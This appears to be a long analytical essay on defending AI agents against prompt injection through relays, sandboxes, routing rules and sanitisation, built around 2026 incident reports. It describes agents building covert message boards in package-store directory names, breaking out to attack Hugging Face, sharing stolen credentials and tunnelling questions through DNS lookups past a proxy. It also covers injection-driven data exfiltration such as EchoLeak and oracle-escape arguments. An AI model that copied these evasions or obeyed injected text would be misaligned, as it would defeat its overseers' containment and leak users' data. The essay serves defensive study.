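Newer designs mostly tighten control over arguments or extend the approach to new kinds of agent. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, notes that an attacker can still choose the arguments of the calls in a plain fixed plan, so it requires sensitive arguments to match values in the user's own request. Without the component that enforces this rule, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Under such a rule, the assistant couldn't pay an account number that appears only in the supplier's email, whether or not the invoice was real.

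Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the right next click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the privileged model write a plan with many branches, so that the agent can respond to the screen without showing it to the planner. With this design, the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. The design is also vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker uses a fake button to push the agent down a branch that the plan already contains. A later system, in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), completed 36 of 86 matched tasks, compared with 22 for the earlier one, but still failed most of them.

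In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of the company's toolkit for building agents. In its example, a public bug report contains instructions for an agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the software then blocks the comment because private data has entered the context.

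Microsoft acknowledges three limitations. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the software treats it as trusted and public, the least safe default. Once untrusted text enters the context, everything afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. When the software asks a person to approve a blocked call, it doesn't show the full reasoning behind the labels.

GitHub's command-line coding assistant has similar experimental support, which Microsoft says doesn't yet cover all tools. GitHub labels material from public code repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. That is a reasonable first guess, but a private repository can contain text written by strangers. If a company automatically copies customers' support tickets into one, for instance, an attacker's ticket would be labeled as trusted.

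### Narrow agents and a vendor's claim

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents that can do less. To find this month's invoices, for example, a developer can give each file to a separate model that answers only whether the file contains an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then counted as an invoice.

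The lost tasks in AgentDojo support their view, at least for agents that must decide what to do from what they read. An assistant that only files invoices or pays suppliers on an approved list loses much less capability, because its developer can list in advance nearly everything it should be allowed to do.

ConductorOne, which sells software for managing employees' access to computer systems, has built narrow agents of this kind. Its *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes quarantined agents that read employees' reasons for wanting access, and privileged agents that approve or deny the requests. The company claims that even a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go", since it has no tool for approving anything and no knowledge of the wider system. ConductorOne is describing its own product and gives no test results.

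The claim is plausible about tools, but ConductorOne also says that its quarantined agents usually pass on a choice from a fixed list and sometimes a cleaned-up summary, which the privileged agent uses to make its decision. Willison's pattern forbids passing on such a summary, because a hijacked model could have written it. A compromised agent could describe a weak reason for access as an urgent one, and the privileged agent could not check that description against the employee's own words because it never sees them.

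## The case that forwarded text keeps the risk open

ConductorOne's approval agent reads a summary because it can't decide without one. The third view of forwarded messages starts from that dependence, which exists wherever there is a relay. The argument has five premises:

1. A developer builds a relay so that the reader will use what the model wrote.
2. Content that the reader uses influences what the reader does.
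3. Nothing in natural language reliably separates data from instructions, so a reader can't take in the facts and be sure of ignoring any commands.
4. A trusted relay lends the message its own standing, so the reader doubts it less.
5. Influence over a reader with authority is enough to cause serious harm.

If all five are true, a serious risk remains however strong the sandbox is. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, and some parts are much better supported than others.

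### From usefulness to influence

Few developers would build a relay for text that nobody uses. Even in Willison's dual-model pattern, the user reads the summary, though the privileged model never does.

Raghavan and Schneier (2025) make a similar point about an agent's inputs in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a framework for understanding decisions in adversarial situations. They argue that an agent must observe untrusted sources to be useful, and that attackers exploit this same access. A relay doesn't remove this problem, because the main agent in the email assistant still observes the supplier's email through the summary, and a summary that revealed nothing about the email would be useless.

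A little notation shows what follows from use. Let M be the set of messages the quarantined model could write, and let a(m) be what the main agent does after reading message m. If a(m) is the same for every m, the developer could delete the relay and nothing would change. If a(m) varies, whoever chooses the message also chooses an action from the set

A = {a(m) : m ∈ M}.

The developer has a small part of A in mind, such as moving a meeting or paying €1,200 to a known account, but a hijacker can choose any action in A. (A real agent's response is partly random, which complicates the notation but doesn't change the argument.) So the first two premises are close to true by definition, but they establish only that A contains more than one action, not that any of those actions is harmful.

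### Data, instructions and persuasion

If the main agent treats the summary purely as information, A contains only different ways of doing what the user asked, including ways that use wrong dates or sums. If the agent also follows instructions in the summary, A may include anything the agent's tools allow.

Raghavan and Schneier think prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's language models because, much as David C argues, nothing marks some parts of the text as having more authority than others. They briefly reject the usual remedies. An attacker can imitate the markers that a developer puts around untrusted text, or claim a higher rank in a hierarchy of instructions. They say that using separate models doubles the attack surface, and that a summary of a conversation containing injected instructions includes those instructions.

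People who make this case dismiss separate models too quickly. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, because ordinary software tracked where each value came from, which the model couldn't do. However, CaMeL's privileged model avoids reading the untrusted text at all. When a model with authority does read free text, it still can't reliably separate instructions from data. Training has made models ignore most embedded instructions, but Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 5–6% after 100 attempts, which is too high to call that reliable.

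A message can also influence a model without giving it an instruction. Green cites analysts at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. They noticed that the model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" in the transcripts. Green advises caution about this observation, which is an impression rather than a measurement. If it holds up, even a perfect way of marking instructions would leave the model reading the message open to persuasion.

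### Trust escalation between agents

Anthropic uses "multi-agent trust escalation" to describe how a report can gain trust as it passes between models. A sub-agent that reads untrusted content for a main agent can return structured facts instead of the raw text, which keeps the attacker's exact words away from the main agent. The main agent loses that benefit if it trusts the report more than a raw tool result because the report came from its own sub-agent.

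In the email assistant, an oddly phrased message from an unfamiliar address saying that a supplier has new bank details should look suspicious. Even an honest summary might include only the claim about the bank details because it is short, leaving out the address and the odd phrasing, which were the best clues that something was wrong. The summary also comes from a component the developer built, which can make the claim seem more trustworthy.

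Ordinary tools create a similar problem. Anthropic points out that auditing a connector, the software that links an agent to an outside service, doesn't cover the text it fetches. The company recommends scanning results from networked tools as rigorously as web pages, before the model reads them. If a hostile result steers an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

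People can also make a message seem more trustworthy by passing it on. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked in the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the text. Anthropic doesn't report that any agent did, but the staff had moved a hostile prompt from a researcher's test email into a trusted workplace channel.

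*BrokenClaw Part 2* describes a February 2026 demonstration in which an email sub-agent in the personal assistant OpenClaw could only forward a summary, but still led the main agent to act on an outsider's request. The software behaved as designed and documented. A single demonstration shows that this kind of separation can fail, but not how often it does.

A developer can decline to give the report extra trust. FIDES does this by giving a summary the same label as the email it came from. Anthropic describes a tradeoff here, since giving agents different levels of trust exposes a system to trust escalation. But a main agent that treats all reports as untrusted can't safely do much with them.

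The premise about standing is therefore true of only some systems. The wider argument does not depend on it, because a main agent that gives the summary no extra trust is still roughly as exposed as one that reads the email itself.

### Green's obedient agents

In a September 2026 essay on whether sandboxing is enough, Green tries to judge between security engineers and alignment researchers. The engineers say that AI companies need better infrastructure. The alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, say that a sufficiently intelligent agent will get past any sandbox, so its aims must be harmless. Green agrees with the engineers that the companies haven't contained their agents properly, so he thinks nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure caused this year's escapes.

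He doesn't expect proper containment to be enough, because useful agents need information. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate that visitors and packages pass through all day. The walls still help because they force all the traffic through one gate, but somebody has to inspect that traffic. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so the inspector will be another model, probably a cheaper and less capable one than the model it inspects. The inspector won't be trustworthy if its developer can't build a trustworthy model.

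This argument fits agents in training better than the email assistant. Green quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says that a training environment may need hundreds of tools and that thousands of researchers keep changing these environments. The email assistant's quarantined model needs only one email and writes two sentences. A person could read those, although the approval figures from Claude Code suggest many people would stop reading carefully. A guard that checks the resulting action doesn't have to understand the message. For example, an ordinary program can compare an account number with a list of approved payees.

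Green's final argument applies more directly to relays. He suspects that models are too eager to obey whoever gets text in front of them, and that misaligned models are not the main problem at present. He cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, in which one agent had judged the attack "clearly unethical" but reversed itself when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI noted that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents" and plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

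These observations come from agents at work, so they add to Anthropic's warning about trust between agents, but they apply imperfectly to the email assistant. The agents in that incident were cooperating on an attack, whereas the assistant's main agent has a standing request from its user and no reason to treat a supplier's summary as an order from a colleague.

Green also considers Muse, a personal agent from Meta. It runs in a container and can't reach the user's credentials. Classifiers outside the sandbox check whether its actions are safe, and Sentinel, a component with fixed rules, makes the final decisions. Green admires the design but still expects a self-spreading message to get through eventually. He compares the difficult part, deciding which requests to permit, to the thirty-year contest that spam filters and antivirus software have been losing.

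That comparison supports a weaker conclusion than his. Spam filters have never stopped all spam, but they stop enough for email to remain useful. An occasional failure is much worse in an agent that can empty a bank account than in one that can only draft replies, so a failure rate that is intolerable for the first could be acceptable for the second.

His essay ends with the fear of "a swarm of perfectly amenable agents that never leave their sandboxes", each obeying a person with no right to give it orders. A stronger sandbox would do little to prevent that, since the agents would use only the access their owners gave them.

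### Oracles, 2012 and after

The argument is older than language-model agents. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They were concerned that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to direct the future, and they found that even restricting it to answering questions presents considerable challenges.

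*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system can still affect the world through its answers. The paper models the oracle as an agent that maximises a reward and receives the highest possible reward for escaping. It then assumes that at least one answer available to the oracle would eventually lead somebody to release it. In the notation used above, the harmful action is in A, and the model can maximise its reward by finding the message in M that produces it.

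As evidence that such an answer might exist, the paper mentions informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, playing the supervisor, to let it out. The oracle's player succeeded surprisingly often. Role-play between people is weak evidence about machines, and the paper presents its assumptions as pessimistic. It also claims that an oracle can be both safe and useful under those assumptions, so it treats the danger as a design problem, not proof that confinement is hopeless.

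The forwarded-email case requires much less speculation than the older argument. The quarantined model doesn't have to be superintelligent or have its own aim, because the attacker supplies one. The main agent that reads its text is also easier to influence than a wary supervisor, since it is a model trained to follow instructions. The stakes are also lower, since a false payment is less serious than an escaped superintelligence. The older argument matters most if the quarantined model pursues its own aim. Such a model could study how the main agent responds and choose its words accordingly, so the danger would grow with its ability.

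### The reply: influence is not control

Someone can accept that readers use forwarded messages and are influenced by them but deny the fifth premise, that this influence is enough to cause serious harm. The developer can remove harmful actions from A by limiting what the reader can do, without changing the message. For example, a main agent with no payment tool can't make a payment, whatever summary it receives.

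One way to limit the damage is for the reader to rely on the model only for a narrow subject. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), like the other oracle papers, starts from the observation that an oracle influences the world only through its user, but it concentrates on oracles that perform mathematical computations. A user who consults such a system only about mathematics gives it few opportunities to mislead them about anything else, and can often check the answer. The paper still warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in an oracle's architecture to manipulate the user.

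Another way is to restrict what the reader may do. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do once it gets there. Its example is a gym agent whose permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends authorizing every action according to the person the agent acts for, the action itself, the resource and the conditions. For an invoice, a developer could allow the main agent to pay on this user's behalf, only to this supplier's known account, and only up to €1,500 a month. A hijacked summary could then cause the agent to overpay the real supplier, but not to pay the attacker.

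Anthropic similarly says that an agent with read-only database access can be deployed far more broadly than one that can write to a live system. Such limits reduce the harm a false or hostile message can cause, but neither organisation claims that they make the text trustworthy.

The reply refutes the claim that forwarded text gives its author control over everything the reader can do. It is weaker when the reader needs broad authority to be useful, such as an assistant whose user wants it to pay new suppliers. It is weaker still when the reader is a person, because a developer can take a payment tool away from an agent but can't stop a user who believes a false security warning from calling the number in it.

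CoSAI also requires delegated authority to narrow at each step of a chain. The email assistant already satisfies that rule, since the user gives the main agent some authority and the main agent gives the quarantined model almost none. But the summary travels in the opposite direction, from the component with the least authority to one that can spend money. Narrowing the quarantined model's authority further would not protect the user from a false summary, so protection depends on limiting the main agent's own actions.

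## Whether a fixed route stays fixed

A developer can also limit how the summary reaches the main agent. Constrained routing means setting rules outside the model that fix who may receive its messages, when and how often. The rules can also fix the length of each message and the credentials used to send it.

| What the rule fixes | In the email assistant | Harm it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The summary goes only to the main agent | Secrets reaching a stranger, or a hostile message spreading to other agents |
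| Timing | The script delivers the summary after the session has closed | The model adapting its next message to the reader's response, or signalling by when it writes |
| Frequency | One summary per email | Repeated attempts to hijack the reader |
| Size | Two sentences | Bulk theft of data, or long and elaborate instructions |
| Credentials | The relay signs in with a token for this user and this session | Delivery into someone else's account |

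The rules protect against some attacks better than others. A two-sentence limit slows the theft of a year of correspondence, but it leaves room for a false account number, which takes only about twenty characters. Limiting frequency can help a lot, because repeated attempts succeed far more often than single ones in benchmark results Anthropic cites. But a limit of one summary per email doesn't restrict a stranger who sends many emails. The developer would have to count messages by sender, and an attacker can use many addresses.

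No routing rule checks whether the summary is true. All five also depend on the designer knowing every route a message can take. Several incidents in 2026 involved channels that nobody had listed.

### Notes in OpenAI's package store

The best-documented case comes from the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research environment in which each agent worked in its own container. Agents often needed software packages, or ready-made pieces of code, which they got through the download proxy described earlier, an internal package store that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. Many agents signed in to the store with the same credentials.

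On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one, and over time the notes grew into a message board. By mid-June agents were writing back and forth on a second copy of the store.

OpenAI states that the agents built this board with the credentials it had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability. Its timeline calls these "reader credentials", which most engineers would expect to let the holder download packages but not write anything. The account of May rests on OpenAI's word alone, because the outside investigators who later examined the incident looked mostly at one week in July. But the account is embarrassing for the company, which makes it easier to believe.

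OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool wrote notes into shared systems, sometimes just as a memory aid, and other agents that found the notes inferred that they were not the only ones there. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

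### Messages in directory names

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, and the staff who investigated found agents using the store as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic took the store offline, which led to a second investigation.

Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the store. It removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the parts of the store with known flaws and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. That may explain why the new restrictions dealt with break-ins but still allowed notes. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

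On 8 July the messages reappeared. Agents had previously written them in files, but now they wrote them in the names of the directories where the store keeps its packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install a package. As the investigators understand it, the software does not explicitly provide for keeping different users' activity separate.

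METR's figures show how much traffic went through those names. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The total comes from a copy of the main board, so it leaves out smaller boards that the agents also used. It is more reliable than METR's findings about why the agents acted, because the investigators based those findings heavily on the work of AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

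The investigators also found that the agents could detect one another before anyone wrote a message. The store kept copies of recently fetched packages, so every user of the store could see what others were installing.

### Break-ins are a separate problem

The message board was distinct from the attack, although the two overlapped. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. In late June, others used a different flaw to give themselves administrator rights. After the rebuild, agents reached an outside website about sixteen hours before the first new message that OpenAI has confirmed, so the second board can't have let them out. It mattered more afterwards, when an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. The agent had found them in a public dataset, and other agents could then use them.

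Flaws and permitted functions need different remedies. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which can patch them. But a patch doesn't remove a directory name, because the store is supposed to create directories. Stronger containers wouldn't have removed the board either, since every container had permission to contact the store. For people who prioritize sandboxing, the board is a harder case than the break-in because the agents didn't need to escape.

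Rules about timing, such as closing the quarantined model's session after each summary, also achieve much less if the model can leave something in a store for a later session. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

### The right address and the wrong account

The agents in OpenAI's store communicated inside the company's own systems. In a case at Anthropic, data went to an outsider even though the network rules worked as written.

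Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses. One of them belongs to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. An outside party disclosed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

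The rule fixed the address that requests could go to, but not the account that received them. Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address lets an attacker use every function available there. Anthropic also added a proxy that passes a request to the service only if it carries the token issued to that session, so an attacker's key no longer works from inside the virtual machine, even at the approved address.

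Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its own servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. A request's origin is visible only inside the machine. But this places the check closer to the code it restricts, so an attacker who took full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it.

### A clipboard between strangers

The security company Check Point found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, an unplanned route between strangers' accounts. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, ChatGPT ran each account's code in an isolated container, and the containers couldn't contact one another. But they could all reach an internal Artifactory store and attach labels to the items in it. Check Point, which compared the labels to "a shared clipboard", wrote a label from one account and read it from another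 moments later.

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim first had to receive a prompt or a shared conversation that directed ChatGPT to the store. The victim's ChatGPT session then picked up instructions through the store, fetched email from the connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's session could collect it. When the data was too long for one label, the researchers split it across several, so limiting the size of labels would have achieved little without also limiting their frequency.

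This was a demonstration by Check Point, a company that sells security products, and TechRadar mentions no real victims. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the route was gone by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the store involved.

The finding still weakens one possible reading of the July incident, that the problem was limited to evaluations. OpenAI stresses that the agents attacking Hugging Face were running in evaluations, without the safeguards it uses in its products. But those safeguards mostly concern what a model tries to do. The shared store was a fault in the agents' environment, and a consumer product had much the same fault.

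Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an earlier unplanned route from ChatGPT's containers to the public internet, which could have leaked messages and uploaded files. OpenAI closed it on 20 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

### A question sent through a name lookup

Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). This lookup also sends a message, though few people think of it that way. The program chooses the name it looks up and receives an answer.

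On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent used name lookups to consult an outside chatbot during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the incident, based on OpenAI's report. The agent was looking for information about a blogger but could search only a stored copy of the web. The web proxy blocked its attempt to contact the chatbot directly, but the environment's name-lookup service could still reach the public internet, so the agent sent its questions through that. It first asked a test question about the capital of France. After getting an answer, it sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from its task and four asked for ways to reach the web.

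OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

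The incident did little damage compared with July's, but its timing makes it more worrying. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had published a plan to stop high-risk workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through another service. Its engineers were deliberately looking for unlisted routes and had recently seen the harm they can do, but they had not yet closed this one. The work was still under way, so the incident doesn't show that the finished design would fail.

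### When a service becomes a relay

A service is a relay if one party can write to it and another can read the result. Every service in these cases met that condition, whatever it was for. Agents wrote directory names that other agents could read. Claude wrote files to an account that an attacker could open. One ChatGPT session wrote a label and a stranger's session read it. In the September incident, the agent wrote a question into a lookup, and a chatbot outside the company could read it and reply.

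"Write" has to cover any action with an effect someone else can observe, including a download that leaves a trace. OpenAI's agents also had a web cache, a centrally controlled service for reading web pages. On 26 May, some of them used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials, so a service meant for reading had forwarded instructions to write.

A list of approved connections doesn't show how many routes a shared service creates. One agent has a route to another if it can change something the other can observe. If n agents can all write to and read from one store, the store creates n(n − 1) routes. For the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board, that is 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 routes. A designer reviewing any one agent would have seen a single approved connection, to a package store.

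If X can send data to Y, and Y can send data to Z, then X may be able to reach Z even though no rule permits it, provided that Y passes on some of what it receives. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 13 October that researchers had found a way for data to leave Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product, through an approved server that then contacted an unapproved one. It also reported that Vercel had no patch yet.

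Some relays belong to people outside the system. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers linked the posts to OpenAI's web-fetching service, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published the story. Outside engineers therefore could not learn from it at the time. A review of OpenAI's own services would not have found the wiki, so the company's designers would have had to ask what agents could change on other people's websites.

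This definition includes almost everything, even Lampson's covert channels, which nobody can list in full. But channels differ enormously in how much they carry. A directory name can hold a whole sentence, which stays there until somebody reads it. A designer who can't close every channel can still start with the ones that carry text.

### What it costs to close the routes

The most thorough remedy is to give each agent or account a separate store, so that no other agent can read what an agent writes there. The operator then pays for more storage and has more copies to patch, and agents wait longer for packages because they can't reuse one another's downloads. The read-only package collection mentioned earlier is cheaper, but an agent must do without any package that nobody anticipated it would need.

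Restricting a store could leave more agents stuck and push more of them to look for another way out. The first note in the store came from an agent that couldn't get a file. In the July evaluation, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the board. Developers who restrict a store should therefore also check that agents can finish their tasks with what remains.

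A second remedy keeps the shared store, and with it a common supply of packages, but removes every field that one user can change and another can see. Whoever runs the store must find all of these fields, in software whose makers may never have intended to separate users, and check again after each update. OpenAI's restrictions in early July show how easy it is to miss one. Stored copies of recent downloads also count as a shared field, so applying this remedy strictly removes much of the speed that made sharing attractive.

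After the attack, OpenAI stopped trying to repair the setup. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages, and the company later removed Artifactory from that research environment. Removing a relay is the surest way to close it, but legitimate work also loses whatever the service provided.

Binding requests to an identity, as Anthropic did, is more selective. It suits a service that must stay reachable, but the operator has to run and maintain software that inspects each request and recognises the right token. Anthropic observes that the widely used isolation tools in its products had been dependable and that the part that failed in the Cowork leak was a proxy it had built itself, yet its fix is another custom proxy. The binding also blocks a user with a good reason to reach the same service through a second account.

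A service can't apply different rules to agents that share one credential, because it can't tell them apart. Checking identity only when an agent writes isn't enough either. Even if each agent on OpenAI's board had had its own credential, the agents could still have read one another's directory names unless the store also restricted who could see them.

Name lookups need their own fix, because most networked software stops working without them. OpenAI has restricted the lookups its agents can make, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026), and Business Standard reports that it added blocks at two independent layers. If lookups were limited to known names, somebody would have to list the permitted ones in advance and update the list as projects change. The greater disruption came from not knowing what else was open, which led OpenAI to pause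 all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

The email assistant avoids most of these drawbacks. Its quarantined model needs no packages, lookups or storage, so the developer can give it none, and the summary is then the only thing the model can deliberately change. The main agent is harder to confine. If it copies a phrase from the summary into the title of a calendar entry, everyone who can see the user's calendar can read that phrase, perhaps including the supplier who sent the email. The developer can keep the entry private or fill in the title from a fixed template, but first has to notice that the calendar is a relay.

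## Whether filtering can make free text safe

Routing rules decide where a summary goes but leave its words alone. Sanitisation means removing, rewriting or blocking parts of a message before the relay delivers it. Developers do this in four main ways:

- They remove active parts, such as links, images and formatting code, which can make the reader's software do something. They also remove invisible characters, which a model reads but a screen doesn't show.
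- They mark the text as untrusted and tell the reading model not to follow instructions inside the marks.
- They run a classifier that labels each message safe or unsafe, and block the unsafe ones.
- They have another model rewrite the message, so that the reader never sees the original wording.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Removing active parts can be deterministic, because a program can delete every image from a summary and confirm that none is left without interpreting the text. The other three methods depend on how a model responds to language. Microsoft classes its marking technique and classifier as probabilistic, and says that detecting prompt injection deterministically is still an open research problem.

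### EchoLeak and images that load themselves

Displaying an image can leak data placed in its web address. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could email the user instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question from the user, its answer could include an image whose address contained confidential data. The user's program loaded the image as soon as it displayed the answer, which sent the data out without the user clicking anything.

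Microsoft had three defences, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier let the email through because it read like a normal business request. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers caught some link formats but missed another. The browser could load images only from a list of approved addresses, but the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, much like the approved address in the Claude Cowork leak.

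Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published its findings, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and its rating in the US National Vulnerability Database is 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

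Of the three defences, only the classifier had to judge meaning. The link filter failed because its list of link formats was incomplete, and a deterministic rule gives guarantees only for the cases it covers. Displaying the whole summary as plain text is safer, because nothing in it can then act as a link or an image, however the attacker writes it. When Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, could leak data through links, Amazon stopped displaying them as links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Plain text is somewhat less convenient for users, but a two-sentence summary of an invoice rarely needs a link.

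Converting a model's output to plain text only prevents attacks that depend on how the text is displayed. In 2025, researchers showed that a hostile email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent use its browsing tool to send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so cleaning the text on the user's screen would not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the problem that August.

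### When the filter and the reader disagree

Before a program can act on a message, it has to parse the message by dividing it into parts such as links, fields and numbers. If the filter and the reader parse the same characters differently, the reader receives a different message from the one the filter approved. In EchoLeak, the display program treated text as a link after the filter had treated it as ordinary text.

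Models can also parse text in unexpected ways. *Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation for the personal assistant OpenClaw, warns that some self-hosted model servers treat certain strings in ordinary text as markers that open a new speaker's turn. A string that a filter treats as odd punctuation in an email might cause the model to process the text after it as a message from its own developer. OpenClaw removes these strings from outside content, which fixes the problem only for the strings on its list.

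In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) study the same problem in tool calls. For example, an invoice might reach the payment tool as named fields, with the account number field appearing twice with different values. JSON, the usual data format, doesn't specify which copy to use. A guard that keeps the first copy could approve the supplier's account while the payment program, which keeps the last, pays someone else, and the log would show the supplier's account.

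Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical inputs to 17 configurations of common parsing and checking software, and most pairs gave different results for some of the inputs. A stranger who can only send email would find these differences hard to exploit. In the researchers' tests, ten models never wrote a repeated field into the call itself, as far as the researchers could see. But the models did copy repeated fields into text inside a field, and two programs could then read that text differently.

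The proposed remedy parses each call once, keeps only the expected fields, and gives the payment program the parsed result instead of the original characters. This stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs. Checking a call and then forwarding its original characters failed against an attacker who knew the design.

A relay can follow the same rule for dates and account numbers by building a new message from the values it has checked. It can't do this for an English sentence, because no standard defines how the main agent must interpret one.

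### Marks and classifiers against an attacker who adapts

Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking untrusted text, can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a symbol between all its words, or encode all of it in a form the model can decode. Software can apply these marks without error, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how well such defences hold up. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences:

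- three that add marks or instructions to the model's input, including Spotlighting;
- three that train the model on examples of attacks;
- four classifiers;
- two that run a hidden test the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Some of the defences were designed against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. The researchers mostly kept each defence's original test and measured how often the attacker achieved their goal. For agents, they used AgentDojo. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had only exploited a flaw in the scoring.

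Many earlier evaluations replayed a fixed collection of known attacks. The main change Nasr and colleagues made was to use attackers that had plenty of computing power and could observe the result of each attempt, revise their approach and try again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Fixed attacks on AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against one of the trained models, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers failed in more than 90% of cases, and the fourth failed in 71%. In a separate study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

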